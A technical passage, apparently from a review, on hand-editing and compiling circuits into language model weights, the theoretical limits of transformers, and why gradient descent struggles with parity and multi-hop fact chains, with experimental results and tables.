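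*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses a similar restriction to change when a model refuses requests, training only selected columns of its MLP output matrices. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for more natural units to edit. They split the weight matrices of a model with 67 million weights into rank-one pieces, so that the model's output on each input depends on only a few of them. As a proof of concept, they rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

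### Installing a new two-part circuit

Oskin's experiments come closer to specifying a new circuit. In one, an attention head in layer 8 detects the word "did" and adds a randomly chosen direction to the residual stream. An MLP neuron in layer 10 detects that direction and makes the word "good" more likely. Where the head was active, "good" rose from 920th to 3rd among the model's predictions, while elsewhere it fell slightly. The edit raised the model's loss on other text by about 3.5%.

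A random direction works because the model substantially uses only about 175 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so most of the signal gets through undisturbed. Oskin didn't need to find an existing circuit but did have to measure the signal as it arrived at layer 10. With measurements from only two text positions, the circuit barely distinguished the right places from the wrong ones.

In a wider test, the neuron had to respond to a word that had occurred earlier in the text. Oskin tried 24 word combinations, each with many settings. For 96% of the combinations, at least one setting brought the target word into the top ten. For 54%, at least one setting did so without raising the loss by more than 10%.

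A new signal can also drive an existing neuron. Oskin read a layer-10 neuron's input weights and added the matching direction in layer 8. The neuron promotes the word "around", which rose in rank from 1,116th to 32nd. Across 12 such neurons, 86% of the effect passed through the intended neuron.

### What circuit edits require

The methods of Zhao and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both need a circuit that already works to some extent. Prakash and colleagues could train only on problems for which the model produced both a correct and an incorrect solution. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct solution to show which parts to strengthen.

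Someone also has to find the circuit. Zhao and colleagues' scores are approximate and can miss parts of it, and it takes separate tests to confirm that a circuit does what people think. Even the circuits for short chains of facts are not very small. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy levelled off only above about 2,000 connections, and with 100 to 300 it fell to about 25% on chains of four facts. Longer chains were harder even with the full 4,000 connections, with accuracy of 68% for two facts and about 40% for three or four.

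Oskin's approach can add a circuit that the model lacks, but a person has to design every part and measure every signal. The circuits also have room for only a few steps in sequence. Oskin placed them in the last third of the model's 12 layers because signals added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of their original direction by the end of the model.

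## Compiling programs into weights

A compiler takes a program and calculates weights that carry it out, without training, so nobody has to design the circuit by hand. The first compilers built a separate transformer for each program, with nothing else in it. In 2026 researchers started compiling programs into language models whose residual streams were already full, which required new techniques.

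### Reversing a word

RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, contains only operations that a transformer can carry out. Each variable has one value per position in the text. Ordinary calculations, such as adding two variables, use only values from the same position. Two operations move information between positions:

- select(k, q, condition) compares k at every position with q at every position and records which pairs meet the condition.
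- aggregate(s, v) gives each position the average of v over the positions that s picked out for it.

Together they do the work of an attention head, since select determines where the head attends and aggregate averages what is there. This program reverses a word:

```
length   = size of select(letter, letter, always true)
opposite = length − index − 1
match    = select(index, opposite, equal)
output   = aggregate(match, letter)
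```

In "cat", the letters have indices 0, 1 and 2 and the length is 3, so the opposite indices are 2, 1 and 0. The first position therefore picks out the third letter, and the output is "tac".

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into weights. It gives each variable its own subspace, a set of entries in the residual stream that no other variable uses. A variable that holds a letter or whole number has one entry per possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. Each pair of select and aggregate operations becomes an attention head, and each calculation within a position becomes an MLP.

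We can compile the program by hand for words of up to three letters, with a start token in front of the word:

1. A head in the first layer gives every token the same score. For "cat" there are four tokens including the start token, so each gets a share of 1/4. The head's value is 1 at the start token and 0 at the letters, so it writes 1/4 into the residual stream. A word of n letters gives 1/(n + 1).
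2. The first layer's MLP turns this fraction into a length. Its neurons have thresholds between 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, the fractions for three, two and one letters.
3. The second layer's MLP looks up the opposite index, using one neuron for every possible pair of length and index. The neuron for length 3 and index 0 computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is the entry for "length is 3" and b is the entry for "index is 0". The result is 1 only if both entries are 1, and the neuron then adds 1 to the entry for "opposite is 2".
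4. A head in the third layer uses the opposite index as its query and 100 times the index as its key. The score is 100 where they match and 0 elsewhere, so almost the whole share goes to the matching position. The head copies the letter there into the output subspace.

These weights reverse any word of up to three letters by construction. They fail on longer words because they have no entry for a fourth index. The second MLP grows quickly as this limit rises, from 6 neurons for three letters to 5,050 for a hundred. The heads also need to attend to later positions, which language models block, so a language model would have to write out the reversed word after reading the original.

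### Adding loops

Reversing a word takes the same number of steps however long the word is, but many algorithms need more steps for longer inputs. Tracr gives each step its own place in the layers, so the number of steps has to be fixed in advance. *ALTA* (A Language for Transformer Analysis) adds loops. It compiles programs to Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

For example, a network can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones by carrying a running answer from left to right and flipping it at every 1. This algorithm needs another layer for every extra bit unless the network reuses the same layer in a loop. The weights of that one layer can then handle strings of any length if the layer runs enough times.

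ALTA also comes with an interpreter that runs programs symbolically, so a programmer can find mistakes before compiling a program into weights. ALTA's main purpose is to show whether a transformer's failures come from its training or its architecture. If a compiled transformer can do a task that trained ones fail at, the architecture isn't the cause of the failure.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

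No compiler can get around the limits of the architecture. The main theoretical result, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 and Sah summarises, is that a forward pass through a fixed number of attention layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The result assumes that each number in the network uses either a fixed number of bits or at most about log n bits for n tokens, and that the position codes are simple to compute.

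TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays constant and a size that grows at most polynomially as the input length n increases.

This does not rule out dividing two n-digit numbers or multiplying many numbers together, which Sah points out are both in TC⁰. Long multiplication takes more steps on paper as the numbers get longer, but a wide enough network can do it in a fixed number of layers.

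A shell game with five cups is harder. Someone swaps two cups at a time, n times, and the task is to give the final order. This is one of the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where circuits can get deeper in proportion to log n. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the game for every n under the assumptions above. An ordinary computer can solve it by updating the order after every swap. Some newer language models also have recurrent layers, which carry a state from token to token. Sah notes that these can reach NC¹.

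Other limits don't depend on an unproved belief. One forward pass does a limited amount of work, so it can't run a program that needs exponentially many steps or one that loops until some condition holds. But all these limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, so for a game of at most 100 swaps, some large enough transformer can give every answer correctly.

Running the same layers in a loop removes the limit on the number of steps. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set the weights of a transformer so that each pass carries out one instruction of a simple computer. The input sequence holds both the program and the memory. According to the paper on *Loom*, a later system, their construction runs SUBLEQ, an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ alone is enough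 to write any program. Programs can run for as long as necessary, but the memory of such a looped transformer has a fixed size.

A chain of thought gives a model more time and memory to compute with, but it uses tokens. The simplest way to record a computation is to copy the whole memory after every step. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) defines such snapshots for a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. Each snapshot contains the used part of the tape, with the machine's current state inserted at its position, so once a computation has used 1,000 cells, each step writes more than 1,000 tokens.

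The transformer in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) writes out only the memory cells that each instruction changes. To read a cell, it finds the last place in the text where that cell's address appears. If each cell holds w bits and an instruction writes to K cells, the step takes 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens. With 32-bit cells, an instruction that writes to two cells, one for its result and one for the current position in the program, takes 135 tokens. Multiplication takes far more because the construction breaks it into w smaller steps.

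Such constructions are often called Turing complete because they can in principle run any program, but their weights may still depend on how long the program runs. One design in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) stores the machine's position as a binary number. The network adds 1 to move right and adds a number made entirely of ones to move left. For example, 0101 + 1111 is 10100, and dropping the extra digit leaves 0100, so the position goes from 5 to 4. A run of T steps needs a chain of about log₂ T adders, so a network built for a million steps has 20 and would need more for a longer run.

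### Percepta's interpreter

Percepta, a company that applies AI in large institutions, developed a more efficient design. In March 2026, it announced in its *Field Notes* a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how it works. The weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that compilers can produce from C. The transformer takes the program as input tokens and then generates a record of the program's execution.

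To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top of it, and replaces both with their sum. The transformer writes one line for each step, with a value (3, 5, then 8) and the change in the stack's height (+1, +1, then −1). Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

Since a transformer can't change earlier tokens, it has to compute the current state of the computer from this record. To find the height of the stack, an attention head averages all the changes in height, and the network multiplies the average by the number of changes. Here, that gives (1 + 1 − 1)/3 × 3 = 1.

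To read memory cell i, a head has to find the step that wrote to it. A step that wrote to cell j gets the two-dimensional key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1). The score is their dot product,

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. For i = 3, cells 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. If a program has written to the same cell several times, the scores are equal and the head would average the values. It therefore needs some additional preference for the latest one, which Tzamos doesn't explain.

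Two-dimensional keys also make the lookup fast. Ordinary attention compares the query with the key of every earlier token, so each step takes longer than the one before. Percepta's heads use only the value whose key scores highest. If we draw the keys as points on a plane, that key is the point farthest in the query's direction, and it is always a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A program that keeps the corners in order can find the right one in about log₂ t comparisons for t keys, or about 20 comparisons for a million keys.

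Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, which is at least 6,000 instructions per second. The transformer ran a Sudoku solver that solved a famously difficult puzzle in under three minutes. The same processor can run billions of instructions per second directly, so calling an external program would be much faster. Tzamos sees the advantage as keeping the whole computation inside the model, with every step appearing in its output.

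The announcement did not document how Percepta got the weights. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but also mentions "compilation machinery" that generates the weights. Percepta's code suggests that the weights were calculated. Percepta describes its public repository, transformer-vm, as compiling programs directly into weights, and *Sketchpad* (2026) dates a repository with the same description to 25 March, two weeks after the announcement. *mlx-transformer-vm*, an unfinished version by an outside programmer, lists the main parts: a language for describing computations, a scheduler, and an "analytical" construction of the weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on the blog austegard.com, also examines Percepta's claims and, as its title suggests, accepts the central one.

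The connection to a language model is also missing. The published network has seven layers and a residual stream with only 36 entries, which gives it about 63,500 weights, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. It can't interpret a request or select which program to run.

### Why older compilers break in language models

A compiled circuit would be more useful inside a trained language model. But Sah explains that RASP and Tracr rely on three conditions that most current language models don't meet: the values in the residual stream keep their size, MLP neurons have biases, and every token's absolute position is available. Sah's compiler works around all three.

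The size of the values changes because modern models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP block, dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A circuit that stored a 7 then reads 7λ, where λ depends on everything else in the vector and can vary by a factor of more than 250. This breaks rules with fixed thresholds, such as "carry if the sum is at least 10".

Sah's solution is to store a known reference value r next to every value x. Normalisation multiplies both by the same λ, so their ratio is still correct. The remaining problem is to divide one by the other using MLP neurons. In the models that Sah used, each neuron multiplies two numbers after passing one of them through the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)). A row of such neurons can divide:

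x/r ≈ (12Δ/π²) Σₖ SiLU(−e^(kΔ)λr) · (−e^(kΔ)λx).

Neuron k multiplies its inputs by e^(kΔ), so each neuron's scale is e^Δ times the previous one's. If λ grows by a factor of e^Δ, neuron k computes what neuron k + 1 computed before, and the sum stays almost the same. With Δ = 0.55, a 250-fold change in λ shifts the pattern by about ten neurons. The error from using separate neurons instead of a continuous range is less than one part in 100,000.

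Many newer models omit biases, the constants b₁ and b₂ in the MLP formula. The reversal program needs them because its lookup neurons subtract 1 before applying the threshold. A compiler could store a 1 in the residual stream and subtract that, but normalisation would rescale it too. Sah proves that no single MLP layer without biases can output a clear yes or no at every scale, because its output shrinks at least as fast as λ². The compiler therefore uses two layers. The first produces a positive number if x is above the threshold and almost zero otherwise. The second divides that number by itself, which gives 1 in the first case and almost 0 in the other.

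Positions are a problem because most language models use rotary positions instead of storing positions in the residual stream. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes a typical version, in which each query and key has 64 entries grouped into 32 pairs. The model rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each pair turns at its own speed. The score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are, so a head can look three tokens back, but it can't look up position 3 directly the way the last head in the reversal program does.

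*What Survives the Reset* uses this property to write an induction circuit by hand into a network with random weights. One MLP writes the same vector at every position. Heads that build their queries and keys from this vector can only distinguish tokens by distance, so they can attend to the previous token, as the circuit's first step requires. The hand-written weights are based on measurements from a model that had learned induction from English text.

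Longer distances are harder to separate. A head that looks for the token at a certain distance gives a token δ places away from it a score proportional to

S(δ) = Σₘ wₘ cos(δωₘ),

where ωₘ is the speed of pair m and wₘ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so the right token scores 1. In one of the models that Sah used, many pairs turn so slowly that the wrong tokens still scored at least 0.61 when all the weights were positive. Sah made some of the weights negative, which brought the score below −0.35 for every wrong token up to 1,024 places away.

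A compiled circuit also needs space in the residual stream. Oskin could send a rough signal through GPT-2's residual stream along a random direction, but exact arithmetic needs entries that nothing else changes. Sah tried clearing space by removing a model's least-used directions, but this made the model useless for ordinary text, so Sah added new entries to every vector instead. The original entries must then be multiplied by √(d/(d + K)), where d is the original length and K is the number of new entries, because the root mean square now covers more entries.

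### A calculator inside two language models

Sah's compiler inserted circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into Granite 4.2 and Qwen3.5, models with roughly 4 billion weights each. The circuits handle whole numbers of up to six digits, as long as products have at most seven digits. The next table gives the models' accuracy on new arithmetic problems and on school science questions, where accuracy should not change.

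| Version | Granite, arithmetic | Granite, science | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 93.0% |
| LoRA trained on 12,800 problems | 42.2% | – | 61.7% | – |
| Compiled circuits | 96.7% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| Compiled circuits, with neurons at only one scale | 8.3% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 91.5% |
| Compiled circuits, without the correction for new entries | 92.2% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

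The last two rows show that the fixes are necessary. The arithmetic fails almost completely without the row of neurons at different scales, and omitting the correction for the new entries erases much of what the host models had learned.

Most of the remaining errors came from how the models wrote the answers, not from the circuits' calculations. On a larger set of 1,200 problems, Qwen's circuit calculated every answer correctly and Granite's got 99.17% right. Granite's errors came from rounding, and its accuracy rose to 100% when its circuit used 32-bit numbers.

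Sah can also prove that rounding at that precision won't cause a wrong carry. The sums inside the circuit are whole numbers of at most 81, and a carry is correct as long as the error stays below 0.5. The largest possible error is less than 0.15 with 32-bit numbers but 1.43 in the 16-bit format that language models normally use, so only tests support the high accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic. Rivadeneira Quintero's AI agent took a similar precaution by using 64-bit numbers for the exact parts of its addition circuit.

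The side effects were small. On 4,392 questions from other tests, Granite's accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. The circuits stayed inactive on all 11,134 texts that should not have triggered them, about half of which resembled real problems. Storing the wider matrices in the usual way roughly doubled the number of weights, but nearly all the new ones were zero. Storing the circuits separately added less than 0.1% more weights and raised memory use from 6.8 to 7.9 GiB for Granite and from 7.9 to 10.7 GiB for Qwen.

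An early version of the circuit also made Granite worse at word problems, lowering its accuracy on a set of 60 from 68% to 37%. Granite normally represents up to three digits with one token, but the circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time. Granite got 19 problems wrong that it had previously solved, although the circuit's calculations were correct in 18 of them. It had misinterpreted the unfamiliar digits, sometimes as decimals. Because the circuit's results have to be in a form the host model can use, Sah fixed the problem by making the circuit group digits as Granite does.

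The compiler needs adjusting for each new architecture. In Gemma 4, the later layers share some of their attention data, and a simple logic circuit placed there was right less than half the time. The circuit was always right when Sah placed it in the first 19 layers. The arithmetic circuits also require a strict input format and ignore expressions such as "888+-25=". They don't do division, although it is possible in principle because it is in TC⁰. Sah left it out to keep the circuits small.

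### One language model inside another

A whole processor, like arithmetic, can run inside a language model. Qwenputer, which Divyansh Agrawal released in 2026, compiles a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5, and an extended version called QwenPU runs a tiny language model as an ordinary C program. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) note in *LM²* that this is slow. The processor executes the program one instruction at a time, so Qwen generates about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story that the tiny model writes.

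Chawla and Dhiman compiled a story generator directly into the layers, which reduced this to one token per character. The main obstacle was rounding. The 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. They therefore trained the story generator under strict rules from the start. Every hidden neuron outputs 1 if a sum z of whole numbers reaches its threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and the possible values of z cover a range of at most 511. Two ordinary neurons can calculate this exactly:

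max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ).

If θ is 5, the result is 0 − 0 = 0 for z = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1 for z = 9. When z can go far above the threshold, a mirrored version of the formula keeps the intermediate numbers within 256.

The story generator has 5.7 million weights and reads the last 16 characters. For repetitions further back, it uses eight memory tables that record which character last followed a given short string. This is the same rule as in the induction circuit, but here the designers wrote it in. The generator takes up 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled version produced identical text to the separate story generator.

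Qwen's answers hardly changed. They were identical to the original model's for 15 of 16 prompts, although this fell to 11 of 16 when the host was a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights. The main drawback was the combined model's size of 18.1 GB. The original Qwen would need less than 2 GB at the same precision. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that running the story generator as a separate program might be just as good or better.

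They also gave up some quality to make the generator easy to compile. It predicts text less well than the tiny model that runs on QwenPU, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894, and it loses track of a story's characters after a few sentences. The generator learned to write stories through training rather than from a specification, and the compiler copied it exactly, including its faults.

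### Tasks for which nobody can write the program

Many tasks have no known algorithm. Story writing is one, and deciding whether an email is urgent is a simpler one. People can describe what they mean by "urgent" and label some emails, but they can't write a program that is right in every case.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) introduces a different compiler for what it calls fuzzy functions. The user describes the task in words, and the compiler, a trained network, turns the description into a small set of weights for a second language model called the interpreter. The interpreter's own weights never change. It can be as small as GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and it runs on the user's computer like any other function.

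In the main version, the compiler produces a LoRA. In an earlier version, it produced keys and values that the interpreter loaded into every attention layer, as if they came from tokens at the start of the text. The interpreter then attended to them while processing the user's input.

Most of the work goes into building the compiler. Once it works, a new function needs only a description. The training set, FuzzyBench-10M, has 10 million examples in over 800 narrow categories. It was built in 29 stages, and every example has a generated "pseudo-program", an intermediate version of the task.

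Both approaches produce weights, but with very different guarantees. With Sah's circuits, anyone can check an answer with a calculator, and the proof about rounding covers inputs that nobody has tested. With a fuzzy function, one can only compare the outputs with people's judgements. An addition circuit that is right 95% of the time is broken, but a fuzzy function that agrees with people on 95% of emails may be as good as possible, because people also disagree with one another. The generated weights also don't specify any intermediate steps, so a fuzzy function can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the networks that learned Equal-Count instead of Nested.

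Many real tasks combine the two. The decision about when to run an exact circuit is often fuzzy. Chawla and Dhiman used Qwen to classify whether a message asked for a story. It recognised all 30 story requests but also sent 4 of 30 other messages to the story generator, including requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower. Sah avoided such mistakes by accepting only a few fixed formats, which meant ignoring problems in any other form. Sah also mentions earlier methods that use training to connect a compiled module to a language model. Training can make the connection more flexible, but the compiler no longer guarantees that the right input reaches the module.

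On 1,319 school-level word problems, Sah's circuits raised Granite's accuracy only from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. The models could presumably already do most of the small calculations, and a calculator doesn't help a model that has misunderstood the question.

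## Why gradient descent misses computations that a network can hold

Sah's compiled circuits did arithmetic much more accurately than a LoRA trained on example problems. But a low-rank change to the weights might be unable to hold such circuits, so the comparison doesn't show why training did worse. Parity is a clearer example of the gap between what a network can express and what gradient descent can learn, because weights that compute it are easy to construct but can be extremely hard to find by training.

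### Ten hidden positions out of thirty

In this version of parity, the input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at k particular positions is odd. The learner isn't told which positions these are. Suppose n is 30 and k is 10. One attention head can put a tenth of its attention on each of the ten positions and output the number of ones there divided by ten. An MLP can then map the eleven possible values to "odd" or "even", so a single layer can express the task.

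Learning it means finding the right set of ten positions among 30,045,015 possible sets. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one. A wrong set gives the right answer on half of all random inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 35 examples, the chance that any wrong set is left is below 0.1%. The search can also be fast, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve a few dozen of those almost instantly.

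Gradient descent can't solve the task this way because it depends on small changes that improve the answers on average. If a network has found nine of the ten positions, the tenth bit still reverses the answer half of the time, so the network does no better than guessing and its partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

We can calculate how weak the gradient is by writing each bit as +1 or −1, so that the answer y is the product of the ten hidden bits. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient for a weight w is the average of (f(x) − y)g(x), where f is the network's output and g = ∂f/∂w. Only the average of y·g(x) depends on the hidden positions. Like any function of 30 bits, g is a weighted sum of products of bits, with one product for each set of positions. The average of y·g(x) is the coefficient of the hidden set's product in that sum. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the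 average of g². If that average is 1, the squared coefficients for the 30,045,015 sets of ten add up to at most 1, so a typical coefficient is no larger than 1/√30,045,015, or about 1/5,500.

An average over m random examples has an error of around 1/√m, so distinguishing this signal from noise in a single gradient takes roughly 30 million examples. With far fewer, the gradient looks almost the same whichever ten positions are correct.

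Intermediate labels make the problem much easier. Suppose every example also includes the running parity after each hidden position. The first label is a copy of one input bit, and each of the other 29 bits matches it only half of the time, so the gradient immediately singles out the right bit. The second label combines the first with one of the 29 remaining bits, and so on. The learner compares 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates instead of 30 million. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) summarises earlier proofs that a one-layer transformer trained to predict intermediate parities needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n and k. But whoever writes the labels must already know which positions matter.

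### Learning long chains from short ones

Statistical-query theory extends the argument about averages to other tasks. A statistical-query learner chooses a function of the input and the answer and receives only the function's average, with an error of up to τ, rather than individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because every gradient is an average over examples, whereas solving equations for parity uses each example individually.

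Wang, Nichani and colleagues apply the theory to chains of lookups. For example, a text may mention that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask on what day John plays. The text connects John to quarterback and football to Sunday, but the connection between quarterback and football has to come from the model's weights. In their general version, the answer is

f(x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)),

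where every σ and π rearranges N items. The σs are part of the input and change from example to example. The πs are hidden and always the same, so the network has to learn them.

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this if k is a power of two. The first layer computes all the single steps, and each later layer joins neighbouring sequences of steps into sequences twice as long. Sixteen steps therefore take five layers. The vectors in this construction get longer as k and N grow.

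Learning the function from full-length chains alone is much harder. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner then needs either at least N^(ck) queries or query answers with an error τ of at most N^(−ck), for some constant c above zero. Since an average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, either the running time or the number of examples grows exponentially with k. In principle, a number of examples roughly proportional to Nk would contain enough information. The theorem assumes uniformly random inputs, and it applies to gradient descent only by analogy, because gradients on a reused training set aren't exactly statistical queries.

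Including shorter chains in the training data removes the exponential growth. If training progresses through chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, the number of examples that guarantees success grows like k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same guarantee holds when training mixes all these lengths from the start. The layers still learn in order, because a layer gets no useful gradient until the previous layer's output is better than a uniform average.

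Both guarantees depend on an unusually favorable setup. The transformer has one attention head per layer and no MLPs, and it can attend to later positions. The matrices that determine what each head copies are set in advance to match the known solution, and each training stage takes very large gradient steps. For k = 16 and N = 5, k⁴N⁶ is already about a billion, so the formula is more useful for showing how difficulty grows than for estimating how much data to collect. A more ordinary transformer with MLPs learned four-step chains from 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps, but failed when every example had four steps.

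*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves even slower growth in data requirements for AutoLearn, an algorithm that learns to predict the final state of a process after T input symbols. With a suitable curriculum, the data it needs grows more slowly than any power of T. The theorem assumes that a base learner, such as next-token prediction, can already learn something from examples of the next state.

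These results concern particular tasks, but *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proposes a measure for any task, the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with knowledge of how often each token occurs, reveals something about the answer. For hidden parity, the degree grows with k because a small part of the hidden set reveals almost nothing. Written intermediate steps can lower it, since each step may depend on only a few earlier tokens. The paper proposes the degree as a close proxy for when ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing, but does not prove this as a general theorem.

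*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies two gaps. The arguments about globality rely on attention in both directions over the original input, which most language models don't have. The globality measure also treats the parity of a whole string as easy, because the number of ones gives the answer, but transformers have trouble with this task on long strings.

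### How much data each extra fact requires

Experiments with chains of facts show similar growth. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues invented 500 people and 20 kinds of relation between them, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on all the facts and on a sample of questions that chain facts together, such as who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. Each fact in a chain is called a hop. The model then had to answer new questions in one forward pass. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

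| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

Going from three hops to four took ten times as many questions, although the underlying facts were the same. The cause seems to be the number of combinations, since four relations with 20 options each give 160,000 questions about one person. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one option for each of the first two relations, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

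The number of four-hop questions needed fell from 2 million to 100,000 when training started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little. This suggests that the order of training can matter a lot in practice, though it doesn't contradict the theorem about mixtures, whose setup is very different.

Interchange interventions on the four-hop model showed that it looks up one person after another in successive layers. Replacing the first intermediate person had the largest effect in the first layer, and replacing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must be at least k/(8pdH), where k is the number of hops, p the bits of numerical precision, d the vector size and H the number of heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person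 the question starts from, and the bound applies only to the most difficult sets of relations. The bound is also extremely loose. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops, so the interventions are much better evidence that short chains use up layers.

### Why comparing is easier than chaining

A model that has learned to combine facts may still be able to combine only some of them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts and many conclusions that each follow from two of those facts. For instance, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model saw 5% of the facts only on their own, with no training conclusion that depended on them.

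The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% of facts was still at most 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect, a clear case of grokking. Its accuracy on combinations of the 5% did not improve in 2 million steps.

Interventions on the model's internal values explained the difference. As in the language models that researchers edited, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact that can come second. If a fact never comes second during training, storing it in the upper layers does not reduce the training loss. This also explains grokking. In one of the experiments, memorising everything meant storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 conclusions, whereas the general solution needs at most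 two copies of the facts. Weight decay gradually favours the smaller solution.

The model did better on comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. It looked up both ages in the same layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. After grokking, it could compare people using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same asymmetry in chains of two facts, where models failed if their training on combinations had not covered the second fact. However, grokking is not a reliable sign that the general circuit exists. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a model can grok without using such a circuit and can form one without grokking.

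### Using the same layers again

One way to give the upper layers access to every fact is to make them the same layers as the lower ones. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a block of four layers several times in each forward pass. With one pass through the block, the model, like the earlier transformer, failed on facts it had never combined in training. With two passes it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs, and with four after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, stayed at zero accuracy, so extra depth didn't help without sharing the layers.

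Shared layers also let a model handle longer chains than it trained on. A model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could handle 19 facts when given more passes at test time. One trained with six passes reached only 14. But too many passes made the answers worse, because the correct answer's score peaked and then fell relative to the scores of other answers.

Most of the training went into learning the shortest chains. One model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, then fewer than about 8,000 for each additional fact. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the rule and that extending it to longer chains is easy.

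Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, also found that repeating layers let a network solve larger graph problems than those in training, which transformers with a fixed number of layers could barely do. But in *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer still made many mistakes outside its training distribution, even though the intermediate entity was available before the second pass. The problem may be the form of that intermediate result, as it was when Shi edited facts.

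### What large models can do without written steps

Older language models did very badly on such questions, but recent ones are much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions like which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

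| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. These results came out in January 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the figures don't show the current limit. The Gemini 3 Pro results are also somewhat uncertain, because nobody outside Google can switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but a few responses may have involved reasoning that the service didn't return.

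The results for the last two models were obtained with filler tokens after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that it also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. Filler contains no intermediate results. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no more layers. Models were also better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at chaining the same number of questions, much as the small transformer was better at comparing than at composing.

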